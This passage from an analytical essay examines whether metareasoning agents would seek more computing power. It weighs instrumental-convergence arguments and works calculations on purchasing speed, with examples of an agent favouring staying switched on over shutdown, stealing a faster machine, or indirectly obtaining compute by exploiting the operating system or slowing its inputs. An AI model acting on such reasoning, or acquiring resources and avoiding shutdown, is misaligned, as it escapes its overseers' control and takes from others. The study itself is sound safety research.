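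The formula depends on the agent having the right numbers about itself. Suppose each second of delay reduces value by 0.008 and the agent divides its time as in the second row, but planning is only a tenth as effective as it assumes. Its solving speed then rises by 40 per cent instead of fivefold, and the net value is 0.785, lower than the 0.821 it would get with no planning at all. Each addition to the metalevel required someone to measure another quantity, and a bad measurement could leave the agent worse off than it would be without the addition. Horvitz and Breese mention separate experiments to estimate these constants for belief networks.

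### How hard exact metareasoning is

A better-informed agent would not necessarily make better choices, because it might be unable to use the information. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three simple metareasoning problems are hard to solve exactly.

The first is to divide time between several problems, each of which has its own anytime algorithm. In their example, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default plan for each city, and computation can find savings. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city. The company therefore cannot find the six-hour schedule by extending the five-hour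 one.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete even if the agent can predict every algorithm's progress perfectly. In the proof, each algorithm makes no progress for a while, then improves steadily up to a maximum. The agent must choose which algorithms to run past this initial phase, which is the knapsack problem again. The difficulty disappears if returns diminish from the start, as they did for the bolt and the gear. But real algorithms often have a set-up phase, and some improve again late in the run when they switch to a different method. Conitzer and Sandholm add that there may still be methods that are fast when the number of time steps is moderate.

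In the second setting, the agent has to choose one action and can test some of the options first. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, each at a different site, or not dig at all. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, while digging at an empty site is worth 0 and not digging is worth 1. The chance of gold is one in eight, and the chances of silver and copper are each one in two. The silver test takes three units of time, and the others take two each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15.

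If the robot has five units of time, it should test for silver first. If there is silver, testing for copper would be pointless, and the robot should use the remaining time to test for gold, because a positive result would raise the expected value of the gold site to 3.33, which is more than 3. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This policy is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for starting with copper and 2.23 for starting with gold. Finding the best first test is NP-hard in general, even if no action allows more than one test and every final value is −1, 0 or 1.

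In the third setting, a robot stands at the edge of a gap, and the only unknown is what kind of gap it is. The gap is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Any mistake destroys the robot, so it must be certain before it acts. To find out, it can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen, or try to walk around the gap.

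With time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, since no other single test can be conclusive. With time for two, it should drop something first. If it hears a sound, it should then check whether it is indoors, and otherwise it should try to walk around the gap. The expected utility is 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts with either of the other tests. A robot that looked only one step ahead would choose the wrong first test. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard, and that it remains NP-hard even if the true state determines the result of every test.

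Lin and colleagues proved that metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than planning. This seems more encouraging, but their agent has far fewer options, since it chooses only between acting and planning. The bound is also relative to planning time, so if planning takes exponential time, metareasoning may too.

In Lin and colleagues' exact version of metareasoning, the agent's description of itself is as complete as it could be. It includes every configuration the planning program passes through, with the contents of its memory, its internal state, and the instruction it has reached. The proof obtains these configurations by running the planner to the end, which defeats the purpose of metareasoning. Lin and colleagues call exact metareasoning "utterly impractical" for this reason and two others. An agent would need to know in advance how its planner will behave, or learn it by trial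 and error, which is harder still. Exact metareasoning also takes appreciably more computation than the planning itself, so the agent would have to divide its time between the two, which starts the regress.

Their practical agent therefore discards nearly all of this description, and to save more time it compares only the two most promising moves. The time it takes to make the estimate then grows only linearly with the number of available moves.

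### Deciding in advance

An agent can avoid much of the computation that metareasoning requires if someone makes its metalevel decisions before it runs. Hansen and Zilberstein's table of when to stop and the mail sorter's sequence of networks are examples. Russell and Wefald also worked out parts of the metareasoning for their Othello program in advance. Furcy (1999), summarizing another chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, reports that they distinguish four architectures by the types of knowledge an agent uses, and insist on the importance of compilation. Compilation here means turning explicit reasoning into a rule that gives the same answer directly.

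A system can also do some of this for itself in idle time, as in continual computation. Horvitz noted that whether storing an answer is better than computing it when it is needed depends on the price of memory, the time likely to be available, and the variety of situations that may arise.

A compiled rule usually contains less information about the agent than the reasoning it replaces. In the earlier example with two checks on action B, the best policy at a cost of 0.03 per check compiles to "check once, check again if the first check passes, take B only if both pass". If the machine slows down and each check comes to cost 0.08, the policy is worth 0.7 − 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.58, less than the 0.6 from taking A immediately. An agent that calculated the value of each check would stop checking, provided that someone had updated its figure for the cost. The compiled agent would keep checking because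 its rule doesn't include the cost.

### Economy or precaution?

These researchers mostly cite time and tractability when they explain what they left out. Horvitz capped metalevel effort to prevent endless analysis, though the cap looks like a safety measure. The papers by Horvitz, Horvitz and Breese, Russell and Subramanian, Conitzer and Sandholm, and Lin and colleagues never cite concern about what a better-informed agent might do as a reason for withholding information from it. They are short technical papers, so this omission doesn't prove that nobody thought about it. Conitzer and Sandholm close by suggesting work on faster algorithms, approximations and algorithms that control the metareasoning itself, which would, if anything, mean more self-modelling.

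The need to save computation and memory explains why Protos looked one step ahead and why Lin and colleagues' agent kept a few numbers from a description that could have filled its memory. It doesn't explain why no agent stored its owner's name or the date of its next shutdown, which would have taken a few bytes. The value of computation explains those gaps better. A fact is worth having only if it could change a choice, and these agents could choose only between a few ways to go on computing and stopping to act. Knowing who paid for the processor would not have changed which option was best for a patient in intensive care.

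## Would a rational agent of this kind want more computing power?

Suppose Protos could also have bought a faster processor in the middle of a case. The argument for a resource-acquisition drive implies that almost any capable agent would want one. Its defenders mainly show what an agent would gain from a resource and infer that it would try to get it. Metareasoning agents are a good test of this inference because one can often calculate what extra speed would be worth to them.

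### The case for a resource-acquisition drive

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave the argument its best-known early form. He defines a drive as a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He begins with the drives of goal-seeking systems to model their own operation and improve themselves. Protos already modelled part of its own operation, but only because its designers had built it to. In a talk of the same title, Omohundro (2009) claimed that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference, to one particular architecture.

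His company's slides, Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), plot utility against computational resources and arrange eight kinds of mind in order. A system with very little computing power takes the same action every time. With more, it can respond to stimuli, learn in simple ways, remember past episodes and deliberate. Metareasoning comes sixth, followed by self-improvement and full rationality. A metareasoning agent therefore already has a fair amount of computing power and could still gain from more. Further charts, one for a simple environment and one for a complex one, add a line for the utility cost of resources. The best amount of resources is then the point at which one more unit adds only as much utility as it costs.

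In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would raise their chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The intermediate goals include self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Extra computing power could run a superintelligence faster and for longer. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that worked out better ways of using the planet. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as fill out a tax return, without having an urge to do it.

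A modest goal does not necessarily remove the incentive. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count, and then check again. Each check adds less expected utility than the last, but if using resources has no downside and no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent has no reason to stop.

Bostrom also sets out conditions under which agents would not want more computing power. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Knowledge and intelligence take time, effort and storage, so an agent may prefer to have less of them. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He adds that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that getting more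 is not worth the effort.

### Attempts to prove it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the argument into a mathematical model. They divide a universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and the resources it allocates there determine what it can do. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows the best available strategy.

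In their simplest illustration, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of four bits, all 0, and the agent values only the 1s in the first region. If it leaves the second region alone, the best it can do is burn two bits in the first region and change the other two, for a utility of 2. Its best strategy is to destroy the second region, even though its goal doesn't involve that region, because burning those four bits gives it enough energy to change all four bits in the first, for a utility of 4.

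Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, every optimal strategy takes resources from it, provided that collecting them yields at least as many resources as it uses and that they let the agent do better elsewhere. An agent that cares slightly about the region would still take from it. In the example, the agent gains 2 from the second region's bits, so it would still take some of them if the state of that region could change its utility by at most 1.5.

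The model covers energy better than it covers computing power, because the agent finds its best strategy without spending any time on the search and so has no use for a faster processor. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this assumes a more or less omniscient system. They leave bounded agents to future work, which they think might reveal incentives that only such agents have, such as the incentive to acquire computing power. So the proof does not apply to the bounded agents that Horvitz and others had been building since the 1980s.

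Alexander Turner and colleagues published a different kind of theorem in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and criticises. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

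V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward in s itself, which the agent receives whatever it does next. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single state that it can never leave, and the second lets it settle in either of two states. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which has which. The first door then gives a power of 2, the average reward, and the second gives about 2.67, the average of the better of two rewards. In four of the six possible arrangements, the highest reward is behind the second door, so the agent should choose that door. If the single state represents being shut down, the agent should stay switched on under most of the possible goals.

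Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions, and that actions leading to more options tend to be optimal. They conjectured that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

### Critics and replies

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that some things would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and the second is that many agents will therefore pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents can have several goals. He writes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A further question is how much of a resource an agent would pursue, and how much it would harm others to get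 it.

Thorstad also doubts that the 2021 theorems support the conjecture about resources. They concern keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues give no extended argument that this leads to accumulating resources. Counting options can also lead to strange conclusions. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If a sensible agent would instead treat Dreamland almost like a single state, because its states are so alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

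Similarly, adding one megabyte of memory to the eight-megabyte computer that Russell and Subramanian consider multiplies the number of programs it can hold by 2^(2^23), a number with about 2.5 million digits. But the best of these programs may sort letters no better than the best program that fit before.

Thorstad's third objection is that one can infer little about an agent with a particular goal from a result about most possible goals. The designers of a metareasoning agent wrote down its objective, so one can use that objective to calculate what more speed would be worth, without averaging over goals.

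The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power-seeking is among them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes his warning that definitions can make the convergence thesis trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, it is useful by definition. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that an agent that likes to keep its options open might not want to disempower humans, since it would then have fewer agents to interact with.

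Other critics accept the incentive but expect it to lead to trade, or expect resources to be so abundant that a powerful system would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that in their model an agent trades only when trading brings in more than taking. It leaves a region alone only if the resources there are not worth the resources needed to collect them, whether or not richer regions exist elsewhere.

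Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He compares situations by the lotteries they offer, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the situation that offers it, and will even accept a small risk to get there. He suggests that money, energy and compute might have this stronger effect, but admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

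Computing speed fits the weaker condition well. Any agent function that is feasible on one machine is also feasible on a machine twice as fast, because a program can always wait. A free increase in speed therefore never lowers the value of the best program, though it may not raise it either. For example, an agent whose objective favoured rejecting every letter would do that immediately on any machine. Tarsney notes that his result is closely related to Good's theorem that free information never harms an agent that maximises expected utility.

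Both results depend on the resource being free. An agent that pays for a faster machine gains speed and loses money, so some lotteries become available and others disappear. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of situations. In one of his examples, going up gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2 and outcome 2 with probability 1/3. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one giving those outcomes probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, the other 1/6 and 2/3. Outcome 3 has probability 1/6 in all three lotteries. Going down offers more choice, but only an agent that prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1 would do it, and without information about the agent's goals, that preference is no more likely than the opposite one.

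He concludes that the thesis has some truth but may have limited use for prediction. He expects it to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

### The three rules on a faster machine

The three rules from "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" can be used to calculate how much an agent would gain from more computing power. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the best program on the original machine is worth 0.25. Russell and Subramanian did not work out the example for faster machines, so the figures for them below are new calculations, which assume that every rule runs proportionally faster and that the deadlines stay the same.

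On a machine twice as fast, r₃ takes 3.5 seconds instead of 7. It finishes before the deadline with probability 0.65 and has a quality of 0.7, so its value is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455. Some longer sequences equal this value, but none exceeds it. The table gives the value of the best program for each kind of time pressure.

| Time pressure | Original speed | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
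| Random deadline within 10 seconds | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.5775 | 0.639 |
| Known deadline at 6 seconds | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fixed cost of 0.02 per second | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.665 | 0.6825 |
| Fixed cost of 0.05 per second | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.6125 | 0.656 |

No entry can exceed 0.7, the quality of the best rule. With the random deadline, the value on a machine k times as fast is 0.7 − 0.49/k, as long as k is at least 1.2. The first doubling adds 0.205, the second adds 0.1225, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The value approaches 0.7 but never reaches it, because the deadline could always fall before r₃ finishes. If speed were free, the agent would always do slightly better with more, like Bostrom's paperclip agent. But at a thousand times the original speed, it would have only about 0.0005 left to gain.

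With a known deadline, the benefit of extra speed stops much more abruptly. If 6 seconds are available, a machine 17 per cent faster than the original has just enough time for r₃, which raises the value from 0.5 to 0.7. Any further speed adds no value.

The gain may also depend on someone changing the program. On the original machine, r₂ alone and the sequence r₂, r₃ both achieve the best value under the random deadline. If nobody replaces r₂ alone, doubling the speed raises its value only to 0.375, a gain of 0.125 instead of 0.205. The sequence obtains the full gain without any change.

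The demand for speed has a limit here because the letters arrive one at a time, however fast the machine is. Suppose instead that the machine has an endless pile of letters and no deadlines, and takes the next letter as soon as it has dealt with the last. Each of the three rules earns 0.1 per second of running time, so a machine k times as fast earns 0.1k per second, with no upper limit as k grows. This is closer to the case Bostrom has in mind when he expects agents with "fairly unbounded" goals to place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if they are in a position to become the first superintelligence.

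### Price and horizon

An agent that can buy speed should compare the price with the gain over all the letters it expects to sort:

buy if N · [V(k) − V(1)] > price.

Here V(k) is the value per letter on a machine k times as fast as the original, and N is the agent's horizon, the number of letters its objective counts.

Suppose that doubling the agent's speed has a one-time cost of 1. With the random deadline, the extra speed gains the agent 0.205 per letter, so it is not worth buying for a single letter. Over ten letters the gain is 2.05, which makes it worthwhile. The agent breaks even at about five letters.

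Discounting shortens the horizon similarly. If the letters never stop but each counts for γ times as much as the one before, together they are worth 1/(1 − γ) letters at full value. With γ = 0.5 that is only two letters, so the agent shouldn't buy. With γ = 0.9 it is ten, so the agent should. That is why it matters that Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources concerns agents with γ close to 1.

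Suppose the agent can choose any speed and pays 1 for each multiple of the original speed that it adds, so doubling still costs 1 and quadrupling costs 3. The agent should add speed until the cost of a further small increase equals what that increase would earn over the whole horizon. If it expects N letters and N is more than four, its best speed is 0.7 × √N times the original. If it expects fewer than four, it should buy nothing.

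| Letters expected | Best speed, as a multiple of the original | Price paid | Value per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.479 |
| 100 | 7 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 22.1 | 21.1 | 0.678 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 69 | 0.693 |

Although the value of a single letter is bounded, the speed the agent should buy grows without limit, with the square root of the number of letters it expects. An agent that expects a hundred times as many letters should buy a machine about ten times as fast. The gain per letter is tiny by then, but it adds up over so many letters that the extra speed is still worth buying.

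The same rule shows when an aversion will restrain an agent. Suppose the agent could steal a machine twice as fast as its own, but its utility function subtracts 5 for the theft. It should refrain if it expects 24 letters and steal the machine if it expects 25. The form of the penalty also matters. If the utility function instead subtracted 0.25 for every letter sorted on the stolen machine, doubling the speed would not be worthwhile for any number of letters. Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for an extreme case of a goal outweighing an aversion, in which an agent values some goal so much that achieving it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He thinks nobody has given good reason to expect developers to deploy agents like that.

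### Charging for time, work or capacity

A time cost makes an agent stop computing earlier, but it can also make a faster machine more valuable, because the machine reduces the time that is charged. With a fixed cost of 0.02 per second, doubling the speed gains 0.07 per letter, and with a cost of 0.05 it gains 0.175. If the doubling costs 1, the total gain exceeds that after 15 letters at the lower time cost and after 6 at the higher one.

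A higher time cost makes extra speed more valuable only while thinking is worthwhile on the original machine. At 0.1 per second, none of the rules is worth anything on that machine, and doubling its speed gains 0.35. Above 0.1, an agent with the original machine should act immediately, for a reward that we can set at zero, and doubling the speed gains less as the time cost rises. At 0.2 per second, even r₃ on the faster machine is worth nothing.

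The heart case from Protos shows the same pattern. A processor twice as fast would have halved the computing time. For the patient with lower blood pressure, this would have saved about 10 per cent of the treatment's full value. In the standard version it would have saved only about 5 per cent, even though Protos computed for almost four times as long.

If the agent is charged for the work done, with no deadline and no cost for time, it should pay nothing for a faster machine. Let one unit be the work that the original machine does in one second, and suppose the agent pays 0.05 per unit. Rule r₃ takes 7 units and gives the same answer on any machine, so it is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35 at every speed.

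If there is also a random deadline, the agent still has some reason to want speed, because a faster machine is more likely to finish in time. Suppose the agent is charged only for the work it has done by the time it acts. The best program is then r₁, worth 0.07, on the original machine and r₃, worth 0.166, on a machine twice as fast. Doubling the speed gains 0.096 per letter, less than half the 0.205 it gained without the charge, so recovering a price of 1 takes 11 letters instead of 5. If the charge is 0.1 per unit, none of the rules is worth running at any speed, so more speed has no value.

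A third possibility is to charge the agent rent on the capacity it holds, whether it uses it or not. Suppose the rent is 0.05 per letter for each multiple of the original speed. With the random deadline, the best speed is then about 3.1 times the original, whether the agent expects ten letters or ten million, because it pays the rent again for every letter. If the agent could instead buy speed outright, at a price of 1 for each multiple, it could spread that single payment over all the letters to come, and its best speed for ten million letters would be more than 2,200 times the original.

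## Which design features kept these agents from seeking resources?

Under the rule for buying speed, a mail sorter that expects ten letters should pay 1 to double the speed of its machine. None of the published metareasoning agents described so far made such a purchase, and several features of their design could explain why. At least one of the researchers considered buying hardware but set the question aside.

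### What Horvitz set aside

In "Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints", Horvitz defines a resource as a costly commodity that inference requires, such as time or memory. He also counts any modifiable part of the hardware or the problem-solving architecture as a resource that someone could extend by spending money, such as a processor's clock rate or its instruction set, the basic operations it can perform. He limits the paper to allocating scarce resources while a program runs, "given a predefined reasoning system", and adds that a general treatment would have to consider how long-term investment in hardware affects the best short-term use of resources.

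The three-rule mail sorter showed this effect, since r₂ alone gets only part of the gain from a faster machine unless someone also changes the program. The choices of machine and program should be made together, but Horvitz separated them to keep his subject manageable.

The crate-stacking robot in the same paper has a reason to seek electrical power, because it weighs its access to power when it chooses its next goals. If it has enough charge left for two crates and ten are waiting, going to a socket first may be the best way to stack them. But Horvitz does not give it the option of a faster processor.

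The version of the paper now in circulation is a revision that cites work from 1990, so these passages may have been written a few years after he first presented it at a 1987 workshop. His December 1990 dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, repeats the robot example.

### The menu and the machine

The mail sorter can also show which design features keep an agent from buying a faster machine. Assume that the sorter expects ten letters, that each deadline falls at random within 10 seconds, and that doubling the machine's speed costs 1, the value of one correctly sorted letter. The purchase takes no time and happens before the first letter arrives. The sorter earns 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 on its original machine and 10 × 0.455 − 1 = 3.55 if it buys the faster one. These figures and the others in this test are new calculations from Russell and Subramanian's three rules.

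The published models give agents a fixed set of options. Horvitz's agents choose from a set of strategies that includes stopping to act. In the model of Callaway and colleagues, an agent can perform one of a set of computations or end deliberation. Russell and Subramanian's letter sorter can only put a letter in a bin or reject it.

If a designer added "buy" to the sorter's actions and changed nothing else, the sorter still should not buy. Its architecture is fixed, so it would pay 1, continue at the same speed and earn 1.5 instead of 2.5.

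Suppose the machine can change but the menu stays closed. A technician might one day install a faster processor, and the sorter would benefit if its sequence included r₃. But nothing the sorter can do would cause the technician to install one.

A closed menu and a fixed architecture are therefore each enough to prevent a purchase, so removing any other feature on its own cannot get the sorter a faster machine. If the designer removes both, buying becomes the best choice, by 3.55 to 2.5. To test whether the other features matter, one has to keep them, one at a time, in a sorter that can buy speed.

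### Computations that affect nothing outside

Callaway and colleagues specify that computations "have no external effects", so the only immediate reward for computing is its cost. Similarly, Russell and Subramanian's rules recommend actions but do not carry them out.

This does not stop a sorter from buying speed when it can, because buying can be a physical action, like dropping a letter into a bin. It matters more in Callaway and colleagues' model, where a physical action ends deliberation. If the emergency manager in the tornado problem could rent a second supercomputer only as her final action, she would get it after she had finished computing, so renting would be worthwhile only if she had another decision to make afterwards.

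If computations can have outside effects, an agent may be able to get more computing power even when its menu doesn't offer any. Suppose the sorter shares its computer with other programs, and the operating system permanently doubles the speed of any program that begins a job with a long calculation. The sorter can get this speedup by beginning the first letter with r₃. Doing so is worth 0.21, slightly less than r₂'s 0.25, but it raises the value of every later letter to 0.455. Even with only two letters to sort, starting with r₃ would yield a total of 0.665, compared with 0.5 for using r₂ on both.

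A closed menu prevents a sorter from obtaining resources only if none of the menu's entries affects the machine the sorter runs on. The published models guarantee this by definition, but on a real computer someone would have to check it.

### Episodes that reset

In Russell and Subramanian's model, the environment resets after each letter, but the machine is not part of that environment, so a faster processor would still be there after the reset. However, their architecture also returns the program's internal state to its initial value after every letter, so the program cannot remember having bought anything.

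If such a program includes a "buy" step, the sorter buys the machine again for every letter. At a price of 1 it loses on each one, because no letter can earn it more than 0.7. The best such program therefore does not buy, although a program that remembered only that it had already bought the machine would gain 1.05 over the ten letters.

At a lower price, forgetting makes the program buy too much speed instead of preventing it from buying any. If each doubling costs 0.3, a program that remembers should double its speed four times before the first letter and then stop, for a net value of 5.49. The program that forgets cannot follow this plan. Its best choice is still to buy one doubling per letter, which gives a net value of 3.51 and makes its machine 1,024 times as fast as the original by the tenth letter.

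The reset also lets a designer find the best program by considering one average letter. This method fails if a purchase can carry over to later letters. A sorter that buys at the start earns 0.455 − 1 = −0.545 on the first letter, so a designer who considered only that letter would reject the purchase, even though it is worthwhile over ten letters.

### A time cost from outside

In all these models, someone other than the agent sets the penalty for delay, either a physician, as with Protos, or the researchers. This does not discourage the agent from buying speed, because time pressure makes speed valuable. Letting the sorter estimate the deadlines itself would make little difference as long as its estimates were good. If it wrongly believed the deadlines were spread over 40 seconds, it would expect doubling its speed to gain only about 0.06 per letter, so it would not buy the extra speed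 for ten letters.

If the sorter controlled the letter feeder, it could reduce the time pressure at no cost. At half speed, deadlines would fall within 20 seconds instead of 10, and each letter would be worth 0.455, the same as on a machine twice as fast. Russell and Subramanian note that slowing down the whole environment is equivalent in their theory to speeding up the machine, but they consider it less realistic. A sorter scored only on accuracy would slow the feeder as far as it could and would then have no reason to seek a faster processor. In their simulation, the score also includes sorting speed, which would limit how far the sorter slowed the feeder.

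*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* has a medical version of the same idea. Among the possible extensions of his work, Horvitz lists stored "resource rules" that give a system more time to compute. For a trauma patient who is losing blood, the system could follow a rule to keep replacing the lost fluids, which maintains blood pressure while it looks for the source of the bleeding. This is the closest Horvitz comes to an agent that acts in order to think for longer, and he presents it as an opportunity for later research. The action is not sinister, since the patient needs the fluids anyway.

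### A utility function that the designer holds

Russell and Subramanian leave the choice of utility function to the designer. In Horvitz's dissertation, a reasoning system should choose whatever maximises the expected utility of "a system user or client".

Storing the utility function inside the original sorter would not lead to a purchase, because the sorter would still have no way to buy. If the sorter could buy, keeping the utility function with the designer would not prevent a purchase. The designer would compare 3.55 with 2.5 and make "buy" the first step of the program. The sorter would then buy a faster machine, although the incentive to do so would be only in the designer's objective.

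What the utility function counts matters more. If somebody else pays and the function leaves out the price, the sorter should accept every doubling it is offered. If the function also subtracts what the sorter's purchase takes away from others, the sorter should buy less. Horvitz discusses a penalty of this kind, which an operating system could apply to the memory it gives one procedure because other procedures then cannot use it.

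### Decisions made in advance

Horvitz's dissertation describes using decision theory either offline, as in the calculation that produces the mail sorter's program, or while the program runs. Offline analysis may even show that the best program for a set of problems does not represent probabilities or utilities.

A sorter whose designer makes every decision in advance can still buy speed if the designer included the purchase in the analysis, but it can't respond to facts that only become known later. Suppose the day's batch is equally likely to hold 1 letter or 19, so the average is still ten. At a price of 1, a designer who must decide in advance should buy, for an expected net gain of 1.05. A sorter that counts the letters before deciding would buy only for the large batch, for an expected net gain of about 1.45. At a price of 3, the designer should not buy, because the expected gain from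 the extra speed is only 2.05 before subtracting the price. The sorter that counts first should still buy for the large batch, for an expected net gain of about 0.45.

Deciding in advance prevents some worthwhile purchases and causes some wasteful ones. Removing this feature from the original sorter would only let it choose its rules later.

### No model of the machine

Russell and Subramanian keep the architecture separate from the environment, so the program cannot represent its processor as an object in the world. Horvitz's term for an agent's background includes its hardware, but he gives the agent no action to alter it.

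If the menu lists the purchase, the sorter needs to know little about its machine beyond the price and the gain per letter. It doesn't need to know that the processor is a box in a cabinet. Uncertainty about what the purchase does raises the number of letters needed to justify it. If the sorter thinks there is an even chance that the purchase will have no effect, it should buy when it expects at least ten letters, instead of five.

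A model of the machine becomes important when the menu has no entry for buying speed. Suppose the sorter can take general actions, such as sending messages and spending money. To get a faster machine by planning, it would have to work out that messaging a supplier, paying and having the machine installed would together shorten the running time of its rules. It could do this only if it represented its processor as something its actions can affect. The lack of such a model can therefore prevent a purchase, as a closed menu does. It is a weaker obstacle, though, because a sorter that learns by trial and error might find that starting with r₃ gives better results on the shared computer, without representing why.

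### The features compared

The table brings together the results for ten letters and a price of 1, except where it gives another price.

| Feature | Removed alone from the original sorter | Kept in a sorter that could otherwise buy speed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed computation menu | Should not buy, since the machine cannot change | Prevents the purchase, unless a listed computation affects the machine |
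| Fixed architecture | Cannot buy, since the menu has no such entry | Prevents the purchase |
| Computations without outside effects | Still cannot get a faster machine | No obstacle if buying is a physical action and more decisions follow |
| Episodes that reset | Still cannot buy | Prevents the purchase at a price of 1, leads to excessive buying at 0.3 |
| Time cost supplied from outside | Still cannot buy, but a sorter that controls the feeder would slow it | No obstacle, and the reason why speed has value |
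| Utility function held by the designer | Still cannot buy | No obstacle, since the designer can write the purchase into the program |
| Optimisation in advance | Still cannot buy | An obstacle only when the decision depends on later information |
| No model of the machine | Still cannot buy | No obstacle if the purchase is listed with its effect, otherwise a serious one |

Two of the eight features are each enough to keep an agent from seeking resources, and both concern what the agent can do. Most of the others affect how much it would buy, at what price, or who would make the decision. None of the eight removes the benefit of a faster machine. That benefit depends on the deadlines and the rules.

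### Were these programs simply too limited?

A simpler explanation is that the programs could do so little that the question of acquiring resources did not arise. Omohundro made his claim about sufficiently advanced systems, so neither Protos nor the mail sorter is a counterexample to it.

In reply, one can point out that the formulas already cover the purchase. Horvitz proposes a way to compare agents over a period of time. In simplified notation, the preferred agent in a given setting is

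A* = argmax Σ t · fᵢ · [V_d(A, i) + ΔV(A, i)].

Here t is the length of the period, fᵢ is how often problem i comes up in it, V_d is the expected value of the agent's best default action, and ΔV is the gain from the agent's best computation. The sorter counts as one agent on its original machine and as another on the faster machine. With ten letters in the period and a default worth nothing, the formula gives 2.5 for the first and 4.55 for the second. Subtracting the cost of the hardware, as Horvitz recommends for a full analysis, lowers the second figure to 3.55. The purchase decision is a comparison of 3.55 with 2.5.

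He assumes that problems are independent of one another, that the same problems come up whichever agent faces them, and that the value of solving a problem does not depend on when it is posed. These simplifications are reasonable for letters. However, it is people who use this formula to decide which agent they prefer.

Russell and Subramanian's definition of asymptotic bounded optimality likewise assigns a value to a program on a faster machine. Even a small computer could easily have calculated the gain from switching to one. With three rules that take 14 seconds in total, their method needs on the order of 3² × 14 = 126 steps to find the best sequence, and about as many again for the faster machine. Deciding whether to buy the faster machine then takes a subtraction, a multiplication and a comparison with the price.

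A lack of computing ability does not explain why these agents never assessed buying computing power. They also could not have carried out a purchase, since Protos had no money and no connection to a supplier. That was a result of how people had built and installed it, and other researchers had already thought about programs that could pay. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, from the same period, describes auctions in which pieces of software would rent processor time. Most of them would need only a fraction of a processor, so renting would be the main way to get time. They could trade off processor use against storage or communication, at prices that varied between processors and from moment to moment. The paper is a proposal, so it is not evidence of how any such program behaved, but it does show that a program would not need broad intelligence to buy computing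 power if someone built the market around it.

The programs also could not generate the option of making the purchase, and the formulas only rank options that somebody has already written down. The incapacity explanation seems right here, since a program like Protos could not have discovered that a hospital's purchasing department was relevant to its patient.

One test that would help tell the explanations apart is to add a single working entry to the menu, "double your speed at this price", and leave the program otherwise unchanged. If the agent failed to seek resources only because this entry was missing, it should start buying at about five letters when the price is 1 and at about fifteen when the price is 3. If it never buys, or buys without regard to the price and the number of letters, some limitation in the agent is also involved. The test is hardly needed for a program that calculates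 expected utility correctly, because the result follows from the arithmetic, but the result is not obvious in advance for a system that has learned its behaviour.

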